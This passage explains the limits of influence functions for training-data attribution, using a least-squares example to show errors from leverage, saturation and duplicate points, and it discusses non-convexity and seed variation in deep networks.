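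In general, the estimate for least squares is $1 - h_j$ times the true change, where $h_j$ measures how strongly point $j$ pulls the fit towards itself. For this line, $h_j$ is $x_j^2$ divided by the sum of the squared $x$ values, which is 0.9 for the first point. If $h_j$ were 0.01, the error would be 1 per cent. The estimate therefore fails for the examples that can change the model most, which are often the ones an analyst wants to find.

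This is saturation in a new setting. If $w$ is the weight of the first point in the fit, the slope is $18w/(9w + 1)$, which is still 1.64 at $w = 0.5$. Most of the change happens as the weight approaches zero, so the derivative at full weight does not reflect it. A second-order correction improves the estimate only to −0.34. Integrating over the weight from 1 to 0 would give the exact answer, but it requires the fitted slope at every weight in between. A path over input features needs only extra passes through a fixed network, whereas a path over training-data weights can require a new fit at each point, which influence functions are meant to avoid.

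Redundancy is also a problem when attributing to training examples. With a second copy of the point $(3, 6)$, the slope is 1.89. Leaving out one copy lowers it to 1.80, and leaving out both lowers it to 0, so testing examples one at a time would suggest that neither copy matters much. But the baseline problem largely disappears, because a training set with one example missing is still an ordinary training set.

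The least-squares calculation does not give the size of the error in a deep network. Zhang and colleagues name the assumption of convexity as a difficulty for influence functions, and a network's loss is not convex. Training may stop before it reaches a minimum, and retraining from another seed can produce a different model from the same data. The difference between an influence estimate and the result of retraining once therefore includes both approximation error and random variation. Averaging over many seeds, both with and without the example, would separate the two, but it would take many times the compute of retraining once without the example. Zhang and colleagues also report that gradient-based data attribution has reached language models with 52 billion parameters, which is evidence that the calculation is feasible at this size, but not that it is accurate.
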